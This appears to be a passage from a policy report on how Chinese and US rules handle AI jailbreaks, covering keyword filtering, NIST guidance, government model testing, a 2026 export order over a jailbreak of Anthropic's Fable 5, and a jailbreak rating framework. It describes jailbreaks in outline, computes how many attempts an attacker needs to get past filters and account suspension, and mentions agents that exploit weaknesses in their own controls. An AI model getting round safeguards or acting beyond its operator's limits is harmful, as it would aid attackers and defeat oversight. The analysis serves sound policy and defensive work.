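Providers must also check what users type, with keyword lists, classifiers or other means. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update. If a user keeps entering illegal or unhealthy content, the provider must take measures such as suspending the service. In 2024 the limit was three such inputs in a row or five in a day, and a single obvious attempt to induce illegal content was also grounds for suspension. The 2025 version lets each provider set its own limit, as long as it discloses it to users.

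This part of the standard treats a jailbreak as the user's wrongdoing and leaves the service provider to detect it and cut off the user's access. How well that works depends on the filter, and keyword lists are poor at catching disguised requests. The list is also only required to cover the first two groups of risks, so it might not include any terms related to ransomware.

In *JailBench*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) judged that existing Chinese-language safety benchmarks generally fall short, and built their own, which was meant to be harder. They work at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which helped draft the 2024 version of the standard.

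### Ten tries

A 90% pass rate on ordinary questions is a poor measure of how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying. If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In twenty attempts it is about 88%. If each attempt has a 5% chance, which corresponds to the 95% mark for refusals, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is still 40%. To keep that chance to 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.5%.

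Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same words will often get the same refusal, so repetition is less useful than the formula implies, though an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes approach can succeed more often than it implies.

A model's failure rate on the question bank also need not match the success rate of jailbreaks against it. The standard would pass a model that scores 91% because it mishandles copyright questions but is very hard to jailbreak. It would also pass one that scores 99% on plain questions but fails half of all disguised ones.

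Suspending users limits the number of attempts, so it could matter more than the pass rate. Suppose the old limit of five flagged inputs a day is the only restriction, and each of an attacker's attempts has a one in ten chance of success. If the filter flags every attempt, the attacker has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once before the account is suspended. If it flags only half of them, the attacker gets about ten attempts and the chance rises to about 63%. An attacker with more than one account would get more attempts.

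### Enforcement

In a note before their translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, the CSET translators write that it is "unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures of this standard are". They cite the cutthroat competition in the Chinese AI industry and the speed at which companies replace their models.

The second reason seems more serious. Regulators have the most power over a company when it files, because it cannot launch without them. After that, the standard calls for a new in-house assessment after each "important" update but does not define "important". A company that changes its model every few weeks has an incentive to treat most changes as minor, though any of them could weaken the model's refusals.

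Some requirements are easier to check than others. A regulator can count the questions in a question bank or put 300 of its own to a chatbot in an afternoon. It is much harder to confirm from outside that a company filtered its training data properly or reads its attack logs. The spot checks planned under the framework would help with this, but a check that used the standard's own test method would not include a jailbreak.

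### The industry ministry's benchmark

A newer project may fill that gap. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for AI models, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). According to the article, the centre, which helped draft GB/T 45654, now considers current frameworks inadequate for complex safety governance and wants a standardised testing platform.

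The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which sends a system many varied inputs to find the ones that break it. Its stated aims include curbing jailbreaks, hallucination and data leaks.

The planned benchmark would improve on the question banks because companies would all face the same test instead of each writing its own, and the test would include attacks. However, the plan refers to 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654. If the list is the same, weapons and cyberattacks will still not be listed as separate risks, and the benchmark could measure how easily a jailbreak produces political content but not how easily it produces malware.

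The benchmark appears to be unfinished as of early December 2026, with no published results or pass mark. It is also unclear whether a company's score will affect its filing, because the CAC leads on generative AI and the benchmark belongs to another ministry.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another institute linked to the industry ministry, runs its own assessments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its first batch of 2026. Registration is presumably voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can choose not to take part.

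### The planned standard for agents

GB/T 45654 covers content. China is also planning a mandatory standard for agents, which can do harm through their actions as well. The Standardization Administration of China ordered the drafting of this standard in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June that covers 29 mandatory standards. The agent standard is the only one of the 29 for which the notice also orders an English version.

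The CAC is in charge of the project and TC260 will manage the work. The lead drafters are the telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT. They have 18 months, until about the end of 2027.

The standard will apply to agents offered to the public. In *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, an article from a telecoms industry newspaper, 宜 (2026) reports that it should turn broad safety limits into testable technical requirements and give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. Regulators could then presumably keep an agent that fails off the market, a firmer consequence than GB/T 45654 has by itself. 宜 also openly describes the project as a way to gain influence over international rules for agents, which may explain the English version.

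It is expected to cover information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and agents that deviate from what the user intended. In most of these cases the user is the victim. Recent security problems with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, fit this pattern. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw in two weeks of April 2026, and that another government centre found many counterfeit add-ons containing Trojans. A standard written in response to such cases may do more about prompt injection than about users who jailbreak their own agents, though limits on permissions would help with both.

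Two related drafts give some idea of what the mandatory standard is likely to require. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that Chinese standard setters have published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. In July 2026, four China Mobile employees proposed a test scheme, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that writes technical standards for the internet. The scheme has 55 detailed metrics in four areas, and its methods include "attack-defense evaluation". The mandatory standard may look quite different from this proposal, but China Mobile is first among the standard's lead drafters, so its staff's interest in testing agents by attacking them is a hopeful sign.

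As of early December 2026, the drafters do not appear to have released a version of the mandatory standard for public comment. Meanwhile, Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, published a voluntary pact on AI agents on 4 November. They promised to assess risks, monitor running agents, and set up circuit breakers that stop an agent when it behaves abnormally, whether because of a technical defect or an outside attack. They also promised users the final say over important matters.

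## The United States: NIST's generative AI profile and misuse guidance

The main federal framework documents in the United States come from NIST, a standards agency within the Department of Commerce, and are voluntary for companies. The federal government has no equivalent of China's filing test.

The oldest of the NIST documents covered here is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which a 2020 law required NIST to write. It is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* means setting policies and deciding who is responsible, and it applies at every stage. *Map* means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing for those risks and tracking them, and *manage* means deciding which to deal with first and then dealing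 with them.

The functions are the same for a spam filter as for a chatbot, so NIST adapts them to particular technologies and settings in documents it calls profiles. The profile that covers large language models is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024). It describes twelve risks and suggests actions for each function.

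### The twelve risks

The last column of this table follows an optional grouping in one of the profile's footnotes. NIST took that grouping partly from an early edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
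| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence, also known as hallucination | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal or sensitive data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing needed to train and run models | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and output that is too uniform | Technical |
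| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI, emotional entanglement with it, or unjustified aversion to it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production of false or misleading content, including disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| Information security | Help with hacking and malware, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
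| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of adults made without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data and components that are untraceable or poorly vetted | Technical |

NIST limited the list to risks for which there was empirical evidence in 2024. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems because it considered risks hard to estimate when the science of measuring AI is immature and developers disclose little about their training data. The list therefore has no entry for AI escaping human control, a risk that appeared in China's framework from its first version. Later editions of NIST's list could add more risks.

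NIST did not apply its rule about evidence very strictly. The discussion of CBRN risks opens with what generative AI may do "in the future", and cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. This is thin evidence, and NIST presumably kept the risk because the harm would be so large. That is sensible, but the same reasoning would have justified including loss of control.

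### Where the profile puts jailbreaks

NIST's profile does not list jailbreaking as one of its twelve risks. It defines the term in its discussion of dangerous content, as "manipulating prompts to circumvent output controls", and says the problem is also relevant to four other risks: CBRN information, data privacy, information security and obscene content.

NIST's generative AI profile puts direct and indirect prompt injection under information security, and discusses jailbreaks under dangerous content. A direct injection that gets past a model's refusal is also a jailbreak, and neither passage explains how to tell the two apart. The profile's optional grouping of risks adds to the confusion, because it treats dangerous content as a technical risk and information security as misuse. If a company gave content problems to one team and security problems to another, the same attack could be handled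 by both teams or by neither.

The profile is meant to help a retailer, for example, address the risk that a customer will jailbreak its chatbot and obtain ransomware. Malware falls under information security. One subcategory of the measure function covers evaluating a system's security and resilience. Its suggested actions include red teaming the system against prompt injection and against abuse that would help someone attack other systems, for example by generating malicious code. The profile associates this subcategory with the people who deploy, monitor and test AI systems. The retailer would therefore have someone try to get malware out of the chatbot. If they succeed, the manage function covers the response, such as adding a filter or delaying the launch.

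The action does not specify how many attempts to make, who should judge them or what success rate is acceptable. A retailer can report that it has red teamed its chatbot whether an intern spent an afternoon on it or hired professionals spent a month.

### Starting from what an attacker could gain

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, wrote it for developers of large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public safety.

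The draft has seven objectives. A developer should identify how someone might misuse its model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose what it has done. The first objective requires the developer to consider what an attacker might want to do before testing the model.

The relevant risk is the *marginal* risk, meaning the misuse risk that a model adds to what already exists. NIST notes that an attack is usually a chain of tasks and that a model helps with only some of them. Suppose a novice must complete four independent steps and has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all four is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the total becomes 0.9 × 0.5^3, or about 11%. A test of that step alone would show a gain of 40 percentage points,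 but the whole attack becomes only 5 points more likely to succeed. This is one reason NIST warns that inexpensive early benchmarks can indicate a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

If safeguards stop this novice half the time, the expected gain falls from 5 points to 2.5. But the draft describes safeguards as "often brittle" and says that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. A developer could therefore have a decent estimate of how much its model would help an attacker, but only a rough guess at how often an attacker would get past the safeguards.

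The draft gives most of the responsibility to the initial developer, which knows the model best and can act earliest. Cloud providers, websites that host models, app stores, researchers, government agencies and ordinary users have smaller roles. In the ransomware example, the retailer would start from what the developer tells it about the model's risks, then focus on adding safeguards and watching for misuse. The draft divides responsibility more clearly than China's framework does. For open-weight models, it suggests that hosting websites adopt terms of service against misuse and monitor for it, but these measures will not affect someone who has already downloaded a copy.

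NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning supports this approach, though it is a technical reference and assigns no duties. It classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It states that no foolproof defence exists. If some jailbreaks will always succeed, developers need to know what an attacker could gain from them.

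### An unfinished draft

There is no sign that NIST ever finalised AI 800-1, though secondary accounts differ on whether it did. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and says more than 70 experts commented on it. The second draft followed in January 2025, with a new appendix on evaluating models. The consultation closed in March 2025, and *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a page on the policy-tracking site Digital Policy Alert, showed no further step by that December. NIST's list of AI news from about February to early December 2026 includes two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-1.

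On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives someone trying to do a task. Uplift is close to what AI 800-1 called marginal risk. The draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official writing, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

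### What changed under the Trump administration

Both the generative AI profile and AI 800-1 grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The second draft of AI 800-1 came out five days before the change of administration, which probably made it less likely to be finalized.

NIST's page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the generative AI profile in June 2026 and described the 2023 framework as under revision. In July 2025 the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The instruction did not mention the profile, but if NIST applied it there too, the sections most likely to change would be those on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. The passages on jailbreaks and prompt injection would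 hardly change, since both administrations have been concerned about misuse for weapons or cyberattacks.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". In 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

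According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the centre is the AI industry's main point of contact in government. It develops voluntary guidelines, makes testing agreements with developers, and evaluates American and foreign models, including Chinese ones. Its national security tests focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a much shorter list than the profile's twelve. It must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so an outsider might reasonably wonder whether it would publicise a serious flaw in an American model.

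### Access to models before release

Five large developers have voluntary testing agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both have since been updated. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

Under the agreements, government evaluators can examine models before and after release, including in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

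Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions is a good way to find out what an attacker could gain, because evaluators do not have to find a jailbreak first and will not mistake a refusal for inability. Measuring how hard the released version is to jailbreak requires a separate test with the safeguards on. The centre also tests safeguards, but the May announcement gives no results or pass mark and does not mention any power to stop a release.

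The centre is also small and unsettled. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this reporting could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring more money and influence.

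By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The Associated Press describes this as an end to publishing research, which slightly overstates the change, since the centre released guidance in October and November. But the missing reports matter more to anyone choosing a model, because the government's advice on testing doesn't show how well a particular model did.

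### Incidents without an attacker

The October guidance covers the kind of risk that the profile had left out as speculative. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their control during training or evaluation. The guidance's central term is "control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set.

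"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. If a prompt injection causes an agent to send money to a stranger, the guidance does not count this as a control incident, because the agent followed an instruction. By the same logic, a successful jailbreak does not count either. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, since an agent that ignores its operator has a different fault from one that is deceived by an attacker. The distinction may be hard to apply when an attacker gives a vague instruction and the agent chooses the harmful details itself.

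Many of the recommended measures would help in either case, including minimal permissions, network access restricted to an approved list, and a quick way to shut agents down. The agency also tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls placed on them, which is striking because it had set such risks aside two years earlier.

NIST may later issue guidance on responding to jailbreaks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general advice on incidents. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The ransomware case might belong in both, because the customer misuses one system to attack others.

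### Voluntary and unmeasured

Critics object that nobody measures whether voluntary actions like these are carried out or do any good. A 2026 NIST report gives this view some support. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, the report found that AI standards often lack clear metrics, and it sketches a way to judge whether a standard achieves goals such as less harm and more public trust. The report concerns AI standards in general, but the profile's action on red teaming also lacks clear metrics.

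The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars. Government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. There isn't yet a standard test for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way.

NIST's defence is that one test cannot suit everyone. The 2023 framework is meant for organisations of any size in any sector, and a hospital, a bank and a chatbot developer face different risks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which introduces a draft method for building evaluations, also notes how much requirements vary between applications. ("TEVV" stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA)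 made a related argument in its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1. It asked NIST to acknowledge the limits of measuring misuse risk and to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance.

This is a good argument against a single pass mark for everyone, since a fixed number of jailbreak attempts would be excessive for a library's opening-hours assistant and far too few for a model that can write malware. It is a weaker argument against reporting results, because the retailer could design its own red-team exercise and still publish the attacks it tried, how many attempts it made, how many succeeded and the judge it used. Readers could then decide whether the exercise was serious.

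The case for flexibility is weakest for the five developers with government agreements. They can afford the work, already give evaluators access, and build general-purpose models that are broadly similar, enough for the government to use the same malware or biology tasks on all of them. A common set of jailbreak tests would be a modest addition. It might still fit some dual-use models badly, and SIIA complained that AI 800-1 presumed too much uniformity among them.

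NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of such tests. Better methods would make results easier to compare if the results are published.

Government purchasing might put some pressure on developers to follow NIST's guidance. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during procurement. A developer can ignore NIST's suggestions without legal penalty, but would find it harder to ignore a large customer that asked for test results before signing a contract. The government has also acted outside NIST's guidance, through an executive order in June 2026 and an export order over a jailbreak.

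## The 2026 United States export order over a jailbreak

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, which it had released three days earlier. Officials had heard that researchers could jailbreak one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

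### A voluntary process, not yet built

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government should examine powerful models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary process.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that these agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before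 anyone else, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. Those partners are meant to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days of government access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer could decline to take part. The agencies' deadline was about 1 August, so Anthropic had no finished process to join when it released its models in June.

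### The release and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so only its safeguards kept ordinary subscribers from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

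Those safeguards included refusal training, later analysis of usage for signs of misuse, and classifiers. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in this margin obtains something Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable providing.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. These accounts can both be true, because a jailbreak can be useful without being universal.

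Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. The findings reached US officials within days of the release. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

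### The order of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

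The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas and to Anthropic's foreign employees. A retailer in Ohio whose customer-service chatbot ran on Fable 5 would also have lost access to the model that evening, even if all its customers were American.

The legal tool was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can use one to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Under the doctrine of "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's home country.

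Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might be diverted to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

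### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Both grounds rest on the doubtful assumption that letting someone use a model amounts to exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply, and never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have long relied on and which were still on the BIS website when the order came out.

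The Commerce Department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the first model's ability, giving someone access to it starts to look like transferring the technology itself. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version.

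The comparison is good on legal consistency, but it may understate the practical problem. Anthropic itself has often complained that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way.

The order's worldwide reach is harder to defend. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied equally to Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

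Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left the jailbreak available to American criminals. The order reduced that risk only because Anthropic couldn't restrict access for foreign nationals alone.

### The return of the models

Mythos 5 came back first. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as for Anthropic's own foreign staff. MeriTalk describes the organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the other model, so restoring it first makes sense if the government's main concern was who the users were.

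Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said that this process should not become the long-term default. No licence requirement backed the request, but after the Anthropic order OpenAI almost certainly knew what the government might do if it refused.

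On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Some of the terms came from Lutnick's letter and others from measures that Anthropic announced itself. According to Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them without waiting to be asked, to help officials develop protocols and standards covering both these models and later ones, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to revisit the decision if Anthropic did not keep these commitments. DW, citing Reuters, also reports that the department could reimpose restrictions.

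Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. Researchers from the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

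When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. But Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration as Fable 5 had in the Amazon case. If those tests are right, the fix did little to keep that material from an attacker. It may still have been worthwhile if someone could have adapted the technique to get more from Fable 5 than Amazon did.

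Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before it publishes them. Neither the company nor the government has published a pass mark for these tests, so other developers cannot tell from this case how resistant to jailbreaks their models have to be.

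### How serious the flaw was

The government's case is that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that gave the public version Mythos-level capabilities. If that was correct, anyone who learned the technique could have used an exceptionally capable hacking tool, and waiting for a thorough investigation would have been risky. Mayer Brown has doubts about the legal basis but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual grounds for worrying about foreign military intelligence services.

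Anthropic disputed that the technique unlocked anything of the sort. On 12 June it said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In its later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit.

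This is strong evidence that the output in Amazon's report was not dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a technique can bypass safeguards even when the output it produces is harmless. A more useful test would have tried the same technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published account gives results only for the vulnerabilities in the report.

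Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a letter asking the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive quotes the letter's complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Most of the signatories had presumably not seen Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders lost than of how serious the flaw was.

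More broadly, they worried about precedent. Repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding a flaw, and the request to the model usually looks the same. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". In SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, argued that defenders have to follow such policies and attackers do not.

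The government can fairly reply that defenders who lose a model for two weeks can still use the previous one. But attackers can too, and if Anthropic is right that older models could do everything in the report, the order achieved very little.

### Who decided, and how

Even people who shared the government's concern could object to how it acted. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He may well be right about the law, but the agencies that know most about hacking did not formally check an order restricting a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people used.

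*An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Stamos organised, asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the export order raised important questions for American AI more broadly (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the eventual settlement but called the episode a lesson in "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

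Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set by statute and based on technical facts. It also warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases would halt, because every developer's safeguards have flaws of this kind. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the evidence on how often jailbreaks succeed supports it.

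CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants, and test the same attacks on other companies' models. The agencies would then judge how serious each jailbreak was and choose a proportionate response, which could range from a simple patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. In June, the Commerce Department went almost straight to cutting off public access.

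### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

A process like this needs a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others while Fable 5 was still offline, and published an early version in July. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's six member companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026). The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

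Assessors give each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. The table follows the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing better than existing models and tools provide | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
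| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope describe how severe a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely someone is to use it. Assessors add the severity and likelihood results to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating.

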